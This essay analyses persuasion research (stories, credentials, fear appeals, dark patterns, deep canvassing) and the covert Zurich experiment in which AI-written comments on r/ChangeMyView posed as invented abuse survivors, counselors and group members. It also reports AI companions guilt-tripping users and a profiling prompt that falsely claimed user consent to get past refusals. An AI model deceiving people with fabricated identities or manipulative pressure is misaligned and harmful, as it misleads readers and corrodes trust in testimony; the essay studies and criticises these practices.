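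Two earlier studies of the same forum, one by some of the same researchers, found little connection between stories and deltas. Nabhani and colleagues argue that scoring stories by degree captures information that a yes-or-no label loses. That can't fully explain the difference, because they still found 86% higher odds for comments with a story when they used a yes-or-no label. Differences in what the models classify as a story probably matter too. None of these studies assigned stories at random, and people with a relevant experience may also know more about the subject, so some of the advantage may come from that knowledge.

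### Experience against facts

Experiments can separate the effect of a story from the knowledge of the person telling it. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies, mostly on American disagreements about guns. When people encountered opponents, or descriptions of them, they usually respected those who shared personal experiences more than those who cited facts, although people expected facts to earn more respect.

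In one study, 153 people in North Carolina discussed gun policy with someone they took for another passerby. The stranger was a research assistant who had memorized prompts and supported the opposing view with either personal experiences or facts. Coders who didn't know the purpose of each conversation rated how the participants responded. Participants treated the assistant with more respect, and as more rational, when the argument came from experience. The study was meant to show how honest people could get along better, but it also showed that a scripted experience can win a speaker respect face to face.

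Kubin and colleagues then asked 408 people to rate an opponent whose view came from harm. Average respect was 5.08 when the opponent had suffered the harm, 4.66 when a friend or relative had, and 4.21 when the opponent had only read about it. In another study, experiences involving harm scored 5.34, relevant experiences without harm 4.55, and facts 3.95. The experience also had to fit the topic. An opponent who cited an unrelated bankruptcy in an argument about guns got no more respect than one who cited facts.

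Someone inventing a story can change the injured person from a neighbor to a brother, or from a brother to themselves, by editing a few words. If these results carry over to persuasion, each change should make the story more effective.

These findings may not fully carry over to persuasion, because Kubin and colleagues deliberately measured respect instead. A listener can respect an opponent and keep the same opinion, and then the story adds nothing to an outcome-only score. The advantage also disappeared when people already agreed or when the topic wasn't moral, such as a preference between blenders. Facts drew the most doubt when they came from an opponent in a moral dispute, and such disputes are common on r/ChangeMyView.

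In a study on immigration policy with 1,412 participants, people rated a layperson's experience as truer (4.77) than a scientist's own research (4.47), and both as truer than facts from a layperson (3.75). They found the scientist about as rational as the person with the experience, but respected the scientist slightly less. Attributing facts to a scientist with relevant research therefore closed most of the gap in truth ratings between a layperson's facts and a personal story. A nurse describing her own ward benefits from both experience and expertise, and so does someone who falsely claims to be that nurse.

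There is less evidence about the effect of group membership. Kubin and colleagues described a Black woman who argued about guns from experience, from facts or without giving a reason, and experience again earned the most respect. They didn't compare her with anyone of another race or sex, so the study can't show what her identity added. They also didn't test experiences of racism or sexism, where membership would matter most.

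### Credentials and reputation

The classic experiment on credentials kept the argument identical and changed only its named source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current controversies. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine named as its source either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, considered trustworthy by 94% of students, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, considered trustworthy by 1%. The main results come from 61 students who completed questionnaires before reading, immediately afterward and four weeks later.

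| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts correct right after reading, out of 4 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Net share of opinions moving toward the article | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Change over the next four weeks, in points | −10.7 | +7.4 |
| Net share after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned the same facts from trusted and distrusted sources, but were much more likely to change their opinion when they trusted the source. The difference was gone after a month. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers at first resist what a distrusted source tells them, then gradually stop connecting the content with the source. Readers also forget some of the content, which weakens the effect of a trusted source, but with a distrusted source the loss of resistance outweighs the forgetting, so agreement rises. They called this delayed rise a "sleeper effect".

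This pattern helps anyone who maximizes a short-term score, because a false credential is most persuasive in the first few minutes, when most persuasion scores are measured. But the experiment had no neutral source, as Hovland and Weiss acknowledge, so much of the 16-point gap could come from distrust of *Pravda*. An anonymous commenter who adds "I'm a doctor" goes from unknown to trusted, which could produce a considerably smaller gain. Results also differed by topic. The submarine article persuaded 36% of readers under Oppenheimer's name and none, on balance, under *Pravda*'s, but on the future of movie theaters a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

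The nearest thing to a credential on r/ChangeMyView is the number of deltas beside a user's name. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, tested its effect with the moderators' consent. Over ten weeks from December 2020, they hid the number for a random half of the 19,965 users who had at least one delta and challenged posts during the experiment. Hiding it made no difference on average, but it cut the rate of successful challenges by 2.3 percentage points (41%) for the 229 users with 40 or more deltas and raised it by 1.2 points (84%) for the 844 users with 10 to 39.

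Posters seem to be impressed by a very high delta count but wary of a middling one. They questioned and criticized low- and moderate-status users more when they could see the count. The groups that showed an effect were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Among users with at least 100 deltas, status helped most when they wrote long replies, which suggests that posters used it as a shortcut when there was a lot to read. *Persuasion Index* (2026) similarly describes earlier research as finding that signs of credibility can raise trust regardless of the argument, but that their effect depends on how involved the listener is, and that too much authority can provoke resistance.

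*Influence via Ethos* (Manzoor, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and found a more uniform result, based on more than a million debates over seven years. Reputation and skill usually go together, so the researchers used differences in reputation that came from how much competition people had faced in earlier debates, and controlled for the text of the arguments. They estimated that ten extra reputation points raise the chance of persuading someone by 31% over the platform's average. They were comparing people with more and fewer points, whereas the experiment compared a visible number with a hidden one, so both results can be right.

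A program keeps the delta count, so a fabricator can't type in a higher one, but deltas won with invented stories count the same as any others. A user who collects enough of them gets a real badge of credibility, which makes the next story more persuasive.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still inform the listener when the two want the same thing, as when a local gives a tourist directions to the station. But a persuader who cares only about a score wants the listener to change their mind whether or not the claim is true, so the listener can't rely on shared interests.

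A costly signal can be believable even when interests conflict, provided it costs a liar more than it costs an honest speaker. It separates the two completely when

cost to an honest speaker < gain from being believed < cost to a liar.

Anyone can type "I'm a nurse" in a few seconds, so the claim doesn't help readers tell nurses from impostors. Suppose a forum asked people who say they are nurses to send the moderators a photo of their license. That might take a nurse five minutes, while an impostor would need three hours to make a convincing forgery. If each would spend up to half an hour to be believed, only the nurse would send a photo. But if the proof took the nurse an hour, she wouldn't provide it either.

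In everyday life, lying about oneself is hard even without a formal check. Friends know roughly what someone has been through, colleagues would notice an invented medical career, and the liar has to remember the story. A pseudonymous forum removes most of these obstacles. Readers could still compare an account's comments and notice that its owner claimed to be a nurse one day and a truck driver the next, but a fabricator can avoid that by keeping a separate account for each identity. The undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView also posted under invented personas, a tactic that depends on readers not knowing they are talking to a machine.

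The larger advantage is that a fabricator can pick the ideal biography for each listener, whereas an honest speaker has only one. Suppose 2% of honest people have an experience that perfectly fits a typical post. An honest user who replies to 100 posts will then have such a story for about two of them, but a fabricator can invent one for all 100.

Suppose 1% of the people who reply are fabricators, and everyone with a perfect story tells it. Then 10,000 replies will include 198 perfect stories from honest people and 100 from fabricators, so about a third of the perfect stories will be false. A reader who knew this would treat a perfect fit as a mild warning sign, but the Kubin studies suggest that people respond to relevance and harm with more respect.

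### What a listener should believe

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how much a listener should move. Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that night staffing at a certain hospital is dangerously low. Someone who works there as a nurse then says that it is. Suppose also that nurses there would say this 80% of the time if it were true, and 20% of the time if it were false, perhaps because some have a grievance against management. The testimony is four times likelier if the claim is true, so the odds in its favor go up fourfold:

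prior odds = 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43

new odds = 0.43 × 4 = 1.71

new probability = 1.71 / (1 + 1.71) = 0.63

Now suppose that half of the people presenting themselves as nurses would make the claim whether or not it was true. The listener would hear it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it were true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it were false. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the new probability is only 0.39.

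| Share of speakers who would say it regardless | How much likelier the testimony is if the claim is true | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 times | 0.63 |
| 10% | 2.9 times | 0.56 |
| 25% | 2.1 times | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 0.39 |
| 90% | 1.07 times | 0.31 |

At a fabrication rate of 50%, an honest nurse can raise the listener's probability by only 9 points, down from 33, because the listener can't tell her from the fabricators. Each fabricator adds only slightly to this loss and shares it with everyone who testifies afterward, but keeps the whole gain from their own story. A score that measures one speaker's effect on one listener doesn't include this loss.

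Even when the listener knows how common fabrication is, a fabricator still gains by making the claim, because hearing it raises the listener's probability from 0.3 to 0.39. But fabricators as a group can't raise such a listener's average belief. Suppose the listener asks one apparent nurse, who either makes the claim or declines to. If half of speakers fabricate, the listener hears the claim 69% of the time and moves to 0.39. The other 31% of the time, the speaker declines, which is evidence against the claim and lowers the probability to 0.10. The average is still 0.3.

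A listener who assumes that everyone is honest moves to 0.63 or 0.10 instead, averaging 0.47, although only 30% of such claims are true. That would count as a gain of about 17 points on an outcome-only score. The gain from invented identities therefore depends heavily on listeners underestimating how common such identities are.

Using several accounts can multiply the effect. Three independent, honest nurses who all made the same claim would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.96. One person with three accounts can produce the same three comments with only a few more minutes of work, and a trusting listener who takes them for separate witnesses would become just as certain.

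### People who posed as activists

People used invented identities on a large scale before language models could write convincingly for them. The Internet Research Agency, a government-funded company in St. Petersburg, Russia, ran Twitter accounts in the names of Americans who didn't exist, some posing as conservatives and others as liberals. Other accounts posed as Black activists, with names such as "Blacktivist", according to *Deen Freelon on Racialized Disinformation*, a summary from CITAP, a research center at the University of North Carolina. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* describes how the agency used racial and political identities to enter distinct groups of real users.

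*Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 5.2 million of the agency's tweets. Earlier researchers had grouped the accounts posing as Black activists with other left-leaning ones. Freelon and colleagues found that 107 of the 218 accounts in that category presented themselves as Black. These accounts drew by far the most reactions per tweet. Other users liked 75.1% of their tweets at least once and retweeted 73.1%, while no other type of account reached 50% on either measure.

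The 107 Black-presenting accounts collected 22.7 million likes, retweets and replies, or about 212,000 each. Roughly 400 accounts posing as conservatives collected 25.0 million, or about 62,000 each, and the 111 other left-leaning accounts averaged about 41,000. The agency's own accounts supplied less than 1% of the retweets and replies that its Black-presenting accounts received, so self-promotion doesn't explain these figures.

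Retweets don't measure changes in belief, however, and people may have shared many of these tweets because they already agreed with them. Freelon and colleagues also couldn't tell who was reacting. The accounts differed in their topics as well as their claimed identities, so identity may not explain the whole effect. A fair test would be to post the same tweets under different identities, as Hovland and Weiss did with their articles.

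It is also unclear whether the agency was optimizing for reactions. If it was, it should have moved staff toward the accounts that did best. Yet it ran nearly four times as many conservative accounts as Black-presenting ones, and the conservative accounts tweeted almost three times as much. Freelon and colleagues found no evidence on whether the agency learned from its results, and suggest that interviews with former employees might settle the question. The agency may have cared more about reaching particular voters than about total reactions, or it may never have compared the numbers.

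## Why emotional pressure works and when it backfires

Emotional pressure acts on the listener's feelings and can work without any false statements, whereas a false identity misleads the listener about the speaker.

Suppose a city is about to vote on a lower speed limit outside a school, and police records show that drivers hit nine children there in the past five years. Two residents write to an undecided neighbor:

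- *An honest appeal:* "Drivers have hit nine children on that road in five years. I'm frightened every time my daughter crosses it."
- *A guilt trip:* "If you vote no and another child dies, you'll have killed her. I don't know how you'd sleep."

Both residents want the neighbor to feel something. The fear in the honest appeal is a response to the nine collisions, and a neighbor who learned that there had been none would have reason to stop being afraid. The guilt trip doesn't depend on the number, so its writer could send it about the safest street in the city. An opponent of the lower limit could send almost the same message about a patient who dies in a slow ambulance.

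A rough test of an emotional appeal is therefore whether it would lose its force if the facts were different. The test is imperfect because a true fact can still frighten people more than it should. Nine collisions, for example, might be fewer than on most roads of that length. But the test agrees fairly well with El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on that distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* and add that manipulation wrongs the listener even when it fails. An outcome-only score misses that wrong because it records a failed guilt trip as a zero.

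### How pressure produces agreement

Emotional pressure can raise stated agreement by directing the listener's attention, shortening the time they spend thinking, or making disagreement unpleasant. The common forms combine these effects in different proportions.

Guilt mainly makes refusal unpleasant. The listener feels responsible for someone's suffering, and agreeing is the quickest way to stop feeling that. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found guilt used on a large scale in apps that offer an AI friend or partner. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user of six popular apps, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics. Some were guilt appeals ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss by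 going. These tactics aim to keep a user talking rather than to change a belief, but most of these companies earn more when people stay longer, so they have a similar reason to keep any tactic that prolongs the conversation.

Fear directs attention. A parent picturing a child under a car isn't comparing a lower speed limit with a crossing guard or a footbridge, and is unlikely to ask about the lower limit's drawbacks. This shift in attention can be an improvement if the parent had been ignoring a real danger. Appealing to fear becomes manipulation when the speaker exaggerates the danger or uses a real one to hide the alternatives.

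Urgency shortens deliberation. "The council votes tonight" is useful information if it's true, but an invented deadline only stops the listener from looking up the collision records or asking a friend. Urgency works well when researchers measure persuasion within minutes, because most of the listener's second thoughts would come later.

A line such as "No decent parent would vote against this" uses shame, or the threat of exclusion, to make disagreement socially risky. This can change a listener's answer without changing their belief. A listener who privately rates their agreement at 40 may say 60 because a lower number would make them look heartless. The score then rises by 20 points. Shame should work best when the speaker or the listener's friends can see the answer, and less well on an anonymous questionnaire.

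Feigned sympathy, by contrast, makes it pleasant to agree. Someone who says "I'd be furious too if the council had ignored me for years" seems to be on the listener's side, and people check a friend's claims less carefully than an opponent's. Real sympathy is evidence of the speaker's motives, so faking it misleads the listener about them, much as inventing an identity misleads the listener about who is speaking.

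### How much fear and pity add

Psychologists have tested fear more than any other form of pressure. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. In each study, some people received a message that emphasized a danger, and a comparison group received a less frightening message or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior was 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), so a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. That is a small effect by the usual standards of psychology, but it would be useful in a campaign that reaches millions of people.

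The frightening messages raised fear much more than they changed minds. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, fear rose by a full standard deviation. More fear doesn't seem to make a message more persuasive beyond a certain point. In 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels of threat, the difference was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. A persuader who optimized for belief shift would therefore have a reason to frighten people, but no clear reason to go beyond a moderate level of threat.

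Adding useful information to a message increased its effect more than making it more frightening did. Messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they told people that they could do what was recommended or that it would work, and 0.21 when they didn't. Messages were also twice as effective when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, as when they asked for a repeated one, such as regular exercise (0.43 against 0.21). An honest health campaign can use both findings, but so can someone selling a fake cure, who has to invent the reassurance but can make it as strong as they like.

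Most of these messages concerned health, and many of the dangers were real, so the average doesn't show how well a fabricated threat would work. In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day, but the effect didn't generally vanish in samples where they waited more than two weeks. There is less evidence on what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

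Appeals to pity for a single victim are reputed to work better than appeals to fear, but the evidence for them is weaker. The "identifiable victim effect" is the tendency to help a specific person, perhaps one with a name and a photograph, more than anonymous or statistical victims. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a correlation of r = 0.05, so identifying the victim accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people helped. On the same scale as the fear result, the effect is about 0.10, or a third as large. It appeared mainly in particular circumstances, such as when a request for money included a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need. Some later replications with large samples have found no effect.

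So a writer who invents a dead brother probably gains little just from making the victim a particular person. If the story wins a delta, other features may explain more of its success, such as the writer's apparent experience, the difficulty of contradicting them, or gaps in the story that keep readers curious. The studies of identifiable victims also mostly measured willingness to help, not changes of opinion on topics like speed limits.

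### Warmth on r/ChangeMyView

If crude emotional pressure reliably changed minds, it should show up among the replies that win deltas. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) looked for it in 3,051 posts and their comments. They used a language model to label replies for ten kinds of strategy, then estimated how each related to the chance of a delta. They also included another model's forecast, made partway through the discussion, of whether the poster would change their mind. A positive coefficient means that a delta was more likely when a reply used the strategy.

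| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

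A coefficient of 0.86 would by itself multiply the odds of a delta by about 2.4, but in this analysis the size of each effect also varies with the forecast. Replies that granted the poster a point or showed some understanding did well, while those that went straight to the flaws in an argument or questioned the authority behind it did badly. Open emotional pressure made no detectable difference, but the category was rare and combined emotional language with personal attacks and rhetorical questions, whose effects could have canceled out.

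The negative result for logic and evidence is less alarming than it looks, because the label covers any reply that contains data, an analogy or an appeal to logic, however poor. Na and DeDeo studied the same forum and separated two styles that this label combines. They found that arguments from causes and examples did better than average, while deductive arguments did worse. Freeborn and colleagues, who don't conclude that sentiment beats reason, suggest that a concession shows the poster how much the two sides already agree on, and that the poster is then readier to consider the evidence.

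The figures are correlations, and some of the causation could run in the other direction, because it is easier to be gracious to a poster who is already changing their mind. The model that assigned the labels may also have labeled some replies empathetic because they were persuasive.

Even with these doubts, the pattern suggests that an optimizer on this forum would gain little from threats and insults and more from warmth. Warmth is much more pleasant to receive, but it is also easy to fake, especially for a machine. A person who despises a view has to make an effort to sound sympathetic to it, and a person who concedes a point in public may have to stand by the concession later. A language model has neither constraint, so it can tell a tenant and then a landlord that each is basically right.

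Akbulut and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between pressure and success in experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. In one condition they told the model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. In another they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive. The model changed beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded. Results also differed between topics and countries, so optimizing for outcomes would push a model toward pressure only where pressure works.

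### Pressure on a sign-up page

Companies have optimized how their websites pressure visitors for years, because they can show different designs to different visitors and count who signs up. Researchers call manipulative designs "dark patterns". One type, confirm-shaming, labels the button for refusing an offer with something like "No, I like paying full price."

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well dark patterns work. They offered Americans a data-protection and identity-theft plan and randomly varied how hard the page made it to decline. Strahilevitz (2022) reported the acceptance rates in a presentation for California's privacy regulator and included a second column that counts everyone who quit the experiment as having refused.

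| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The offer was the same in every group, so the extra sign-ups came from the design. Many people probably accepted because that was the easiest way to reach the next screen, just as some listeners agree in order to end a guilt trip. The aggressive page is unlikely to have convinced three times as many people that they needed protection from identity theft.

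Only the aggressive design provoked a strong backlash. A company that compared only acceptance rates would choose that design and annoy its customers. If it also measured annoyance, it might choose the mild version, which more than doubled sign-ups without an obvious penalty. Backlash is therefore an unreliable check on manipulation, because people react against the pressure they notice.

### True stories at the door

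Persuaders can appeal to emotion without manipulating people, and the best example comes from political canvassing. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 American voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. The method, often called deep canvassing, combines personal stories with nonjudgmental listening, even when the voter says something hostile.

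In the immigration experiment, canvassers knocked on doors in Tennessee and California in the months before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked voters what they thought about an immigration policy, told them about immigrants they knew (or about themselves, if they were immigrants), and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. Then they corrected common misconceptions and explained their own position. A second group of voters got the same conversation without the exchange of stories, and a third group had a brief conversation about an unrelated topic.

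Conversations with stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations on average compared with the brief chat, while conversations with the arguments alone improved them by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. The difference was statistically significant. In more familiar terms, the share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

The effect was small, even smaller than that of the average fear appeal, but it lasted. Support for inclusive policies was up by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. The surveys didn't mention the canvassing, so voters had no reason to answer in a way that would please the canvasser. An optimizer given only ratings taken on the doorstep couldn't account for how long the shift lasted. It would replace this method with any other that produced a larger shift, even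 if that shift faded sooner.

Conversations with stories lasted about 11 minutes and those without lasted about 5, so the extra time might explain some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt it, partly because longer conversations did no better in one of their other experiments.

Canvassers also optimized the method for about six weeks before the immigration trial, trying different approaches on voters outside the study and discussing the results. For example, they dropped a question about a time when voters had shown compassion to someone else, because it did less to help people understand what immigrants go through. The organizers kept what worked, but they were choosing among ways to discuss real experiences and didn't have to invent any.

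The method mostly passes the rough test for an honest appeal. A voter's memory of needing compassion is relevant to how to treat other people who need it, and the canvasser lets the voter draw the conclusion. At the end, the canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind and why, which a manipulator would be unlikely to do.

A skeptic could reply that stories persuade partly by lowering people's defenses. Kalla and Broockman cite earlier research in which people saw stories as less manipulative than arguments, argued back less, and became absorbed in a way that made them less critical. Persuading people by making them less critical sounds uncomfortably close to manipulation. Whether it helps or harms their reasoning depends largely on which criticism it prevents. It helps a voter who would otherwise reject a sound point to avoid admitting a mistake, but harms one who would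 otherwise notice that the story was false.

Deep canvassing would probably still work if the canvassers lied, so it relies on them to tell the truth. In an experiment on attitudes toward transgender people, voters who only watched other people's stories on video moved as much as those who also exchanged stories with a canvasser (0.08 in both groups). The effects also didn't depend significantly on whether the canvasser belonged to the group under discussion. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, later tested several uses of stories separately and found support for letting people hear the perspective of someone in the other group. An actor or a language model could invent a perspective that sounds just as real, and researchers have since told models to imitate deep canvassing.

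### Reactance and the listeners who leave

Reactance is psychologists' term for the resistance people feel when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to decide. A person may hold an opinion more firmly because someone is pushing against it, even if they would have given it up after a calm conversation. Kalla and Broockman connect this resistance to self-image. Changing one's mind can mean admitting an error, and doing so under pressure can also make a person feel like someone who gives in.

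Condemning people for a view makes it harder for them to give it up. If opponents of a lower speed limit are told that only a monster would oppose it, they have to accept that they were monsters in order to change sides. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton described many of Donald Trump's supporters as a "basket of deplorables". The Trump campaign repeated the remark in its own advertisements, presumably because it expected the insult to keep wavering supporters loyal.

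Fear can also backfire. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes an early study by Janis and Feshbach, which described people reacting defensively to alarming messages by no longer paying attention, becoming hostile to the speaker, or playing down the threat. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, made people more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

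These cases seem to conflict with the large review of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which found no circumstances in which such messages backfired on average. But the averages hide a lot of variation, and some individual samples moved strongly in the wrong direction. Warning people about a danger also differs from blaming them for it. Telling smokers that smoking causes cancer makes them fear for their health, whereas telling them "you're killing your family" also threatens their opinion of themselves. A reasonable reading is that fear rarely backfires when the message offers a way to avoid the danger, and that accusations and obvious coercion are riskier.

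Many persuasion scores would miss the backlash even where it occurs. Anger may take time to lead to a decision, such as canceling a subscription or refusing to talk to the next canvasser, and an immediate rating is taken too early to capture that. Failing to count people who leave is an even bigger gap. The acceptance figures for the aggressive sign-up page imply that roughly one person in eight quit before the end. Its success rate was 42% among those who stayed, but 37% among everyone who started. Including the drop-outs shrank the aggressive design's advantage without removing it.

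A stronger reaction can reverse the ranking. Suppose a guilt trip moves 80 of 100 listeners by 6 points, while the other 20 walk out and become 10 points more hostile. An honest argument moves all 100 by 4 points.

| | Average among those who stayed | Average among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt trip | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Honest argument | 4.0 | 4.0 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how an optimizer scored only on the people who stayed would select the guilt trip and persuade fewer people overall. Well-run trials follow up with people who leave, or at least count them. A campaign or an app may do neither. Simulated listeners usually can't leave, which may be one reason models trained on them can learn coercive language.

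De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative farewell messages in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults and found that they increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or because the message had made them angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. A company that tracked only the minutes after each goodbye would treat even the angry conversations as examples of what works.

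## What the Reddit experiment permitted, selected and posted

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView and counted the deltas they received. The setting closely matched the one in the argument, since deltas recorded only changed views and readers couldn't check who was speaking. Many of the comments were written as if by invented people, including abuse survivors and a trauma counselor. The team's planned instructions permitted the models to invent identities, so the experiment can't show that a model told to persuade would do so on its own.

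### From a post to a reply

The team described its procedure in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* For each new post, a language model with web search first checked whether answering it required knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest training cutoff among the models. If so, the team skipped the post. This filter helped protect accuracy by keeping the models away from subjects on which they would be out of date.

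The team then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and readability. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on comments that had won deltas before the experiment.

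Fine-tuning was the only step in which real deltas shaped what a model wrote. Checking honesty at this step would have been difficult, but the team could have removed personal stories from the training comments, since even true ones become false when a model imitates them. The draft doesn't mention any such step.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the prompt used to profile users. In it, the researchers asked a model to act as an expert investigator and look for clues such as first jobs, regional slang and local sports teams. They also falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". They may have added this to stop the model from refusing on privacy grounds. If so, they removed one of the few restraints in the system that didn't depend on a person.

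The models wrote 16 drafts for every post. In the generic and personalized conditions, the drafts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Another language model then judged the drafts in a four-round knockout tournament. The draft paper doesn't give the judge's instructions, but they presumably called for the most persuasive reply. This is a form of best-of-n selection, and a pool of 16 drafts will usually contain at least one example of even a fairly uncommon tactic. The team could have told the judge to disqualify any draft with an invented speaker or an unsupported claim.

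The judge never learned which comments went on to win deltas, so the tournament selected for what a language model found convincing.

Finally, a researcher read the winning reply and posted it, usually about 15 minutes after the original post appeared. The team said this review ensured that nothing harmful or unethical went out. Invented identities were easiest to catch at this step, because the reviewers knew that a machine had written every comment and that any childhood, marriage or job in it was made up. They could have rejected those comments without looking anything up. Checking facts and sources would have taken longer, and the draft doesn't describe anyone doing it.

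The team reported that nobody on the forum raised the concern that AI had written the comments, but Reddit's software flagged many of the accounts. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers started with 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their comments from everyone else, while the other 13 remained active.

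### A ban on lying, with an exception

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quoted a prompt for writing replies from a planning document that Raphael Wimmer had found. The prompt prohibited "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". It also suggested strategies for the model to choose from according to the tone of the poster's opinion, including evidence, logical reasoning, emotional appeals, personal stories and building rapport.

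A language model has no career or family, so letting it share past experiences meant letting it invent them. This also undermined the ban on lying about facts. One account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen firsthand that a "men vs women" narrative hurts the most vulnerable people. The prompt allowed the invented job, but that job was the only evidence given for a factual claim about harm to vulnerable people.

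The moderators listed more examples in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the announcement that revealed the experiment. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a counselor specializing in abuse, a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These personas claimed lived experience, expertise or membership of a group, and the last also took the side that readers would least expect from him.

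Willison picked out a comment on immigration that used the same trick. Its supposed writer was a centrist whose wife's parents had come from El Salvador. He said nobody in her family had ever voted Republican, yet all of them except two aunts wanted strict immigration control. The comment gave half a dozen invented relatives the opposite view from the one readers would expect. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

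The team supplied the deceptive tactic and exempted it from the rule against lying. The experiment therefore provides some evidence of what models do when they are allowed to invent people, but not of whether they would have done so without permission.

### The delta rates

The team commented on 1,061 posts. It dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478 for the analysis.

| | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among all users | Rank among experts |
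|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4th percentile | 98.2nd percentile |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7th percentile | 96.5th percentile |
| Fine-tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9th percentile | 75.4th percentile |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

The ranks compare each condition with individual people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. These comparisons are more informative than the baseline, which includes many hurried replies. The generic models did better than about 96% of experts.

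When the model was given the poster's age, politics and other personal details, its persuasion rate was 1.2 percentage points higher, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Tailoring a reply to the listener in this way is separate from inventing a persona, which is a claim about who is speaking. The small difference between the two conditions doesn't measure the value of personas, because models in both were free to use them.

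The fine-tuned model did worst, although it was the only one that had learned from real deltas, the forum's own score. The team doesn't explain why. The model may have learned to imitate the style of winning comments without the knowledge that made them work. The tournament may also have had less variety to choose from, because one model wrote all 16 drafts instead of three models sharing them.

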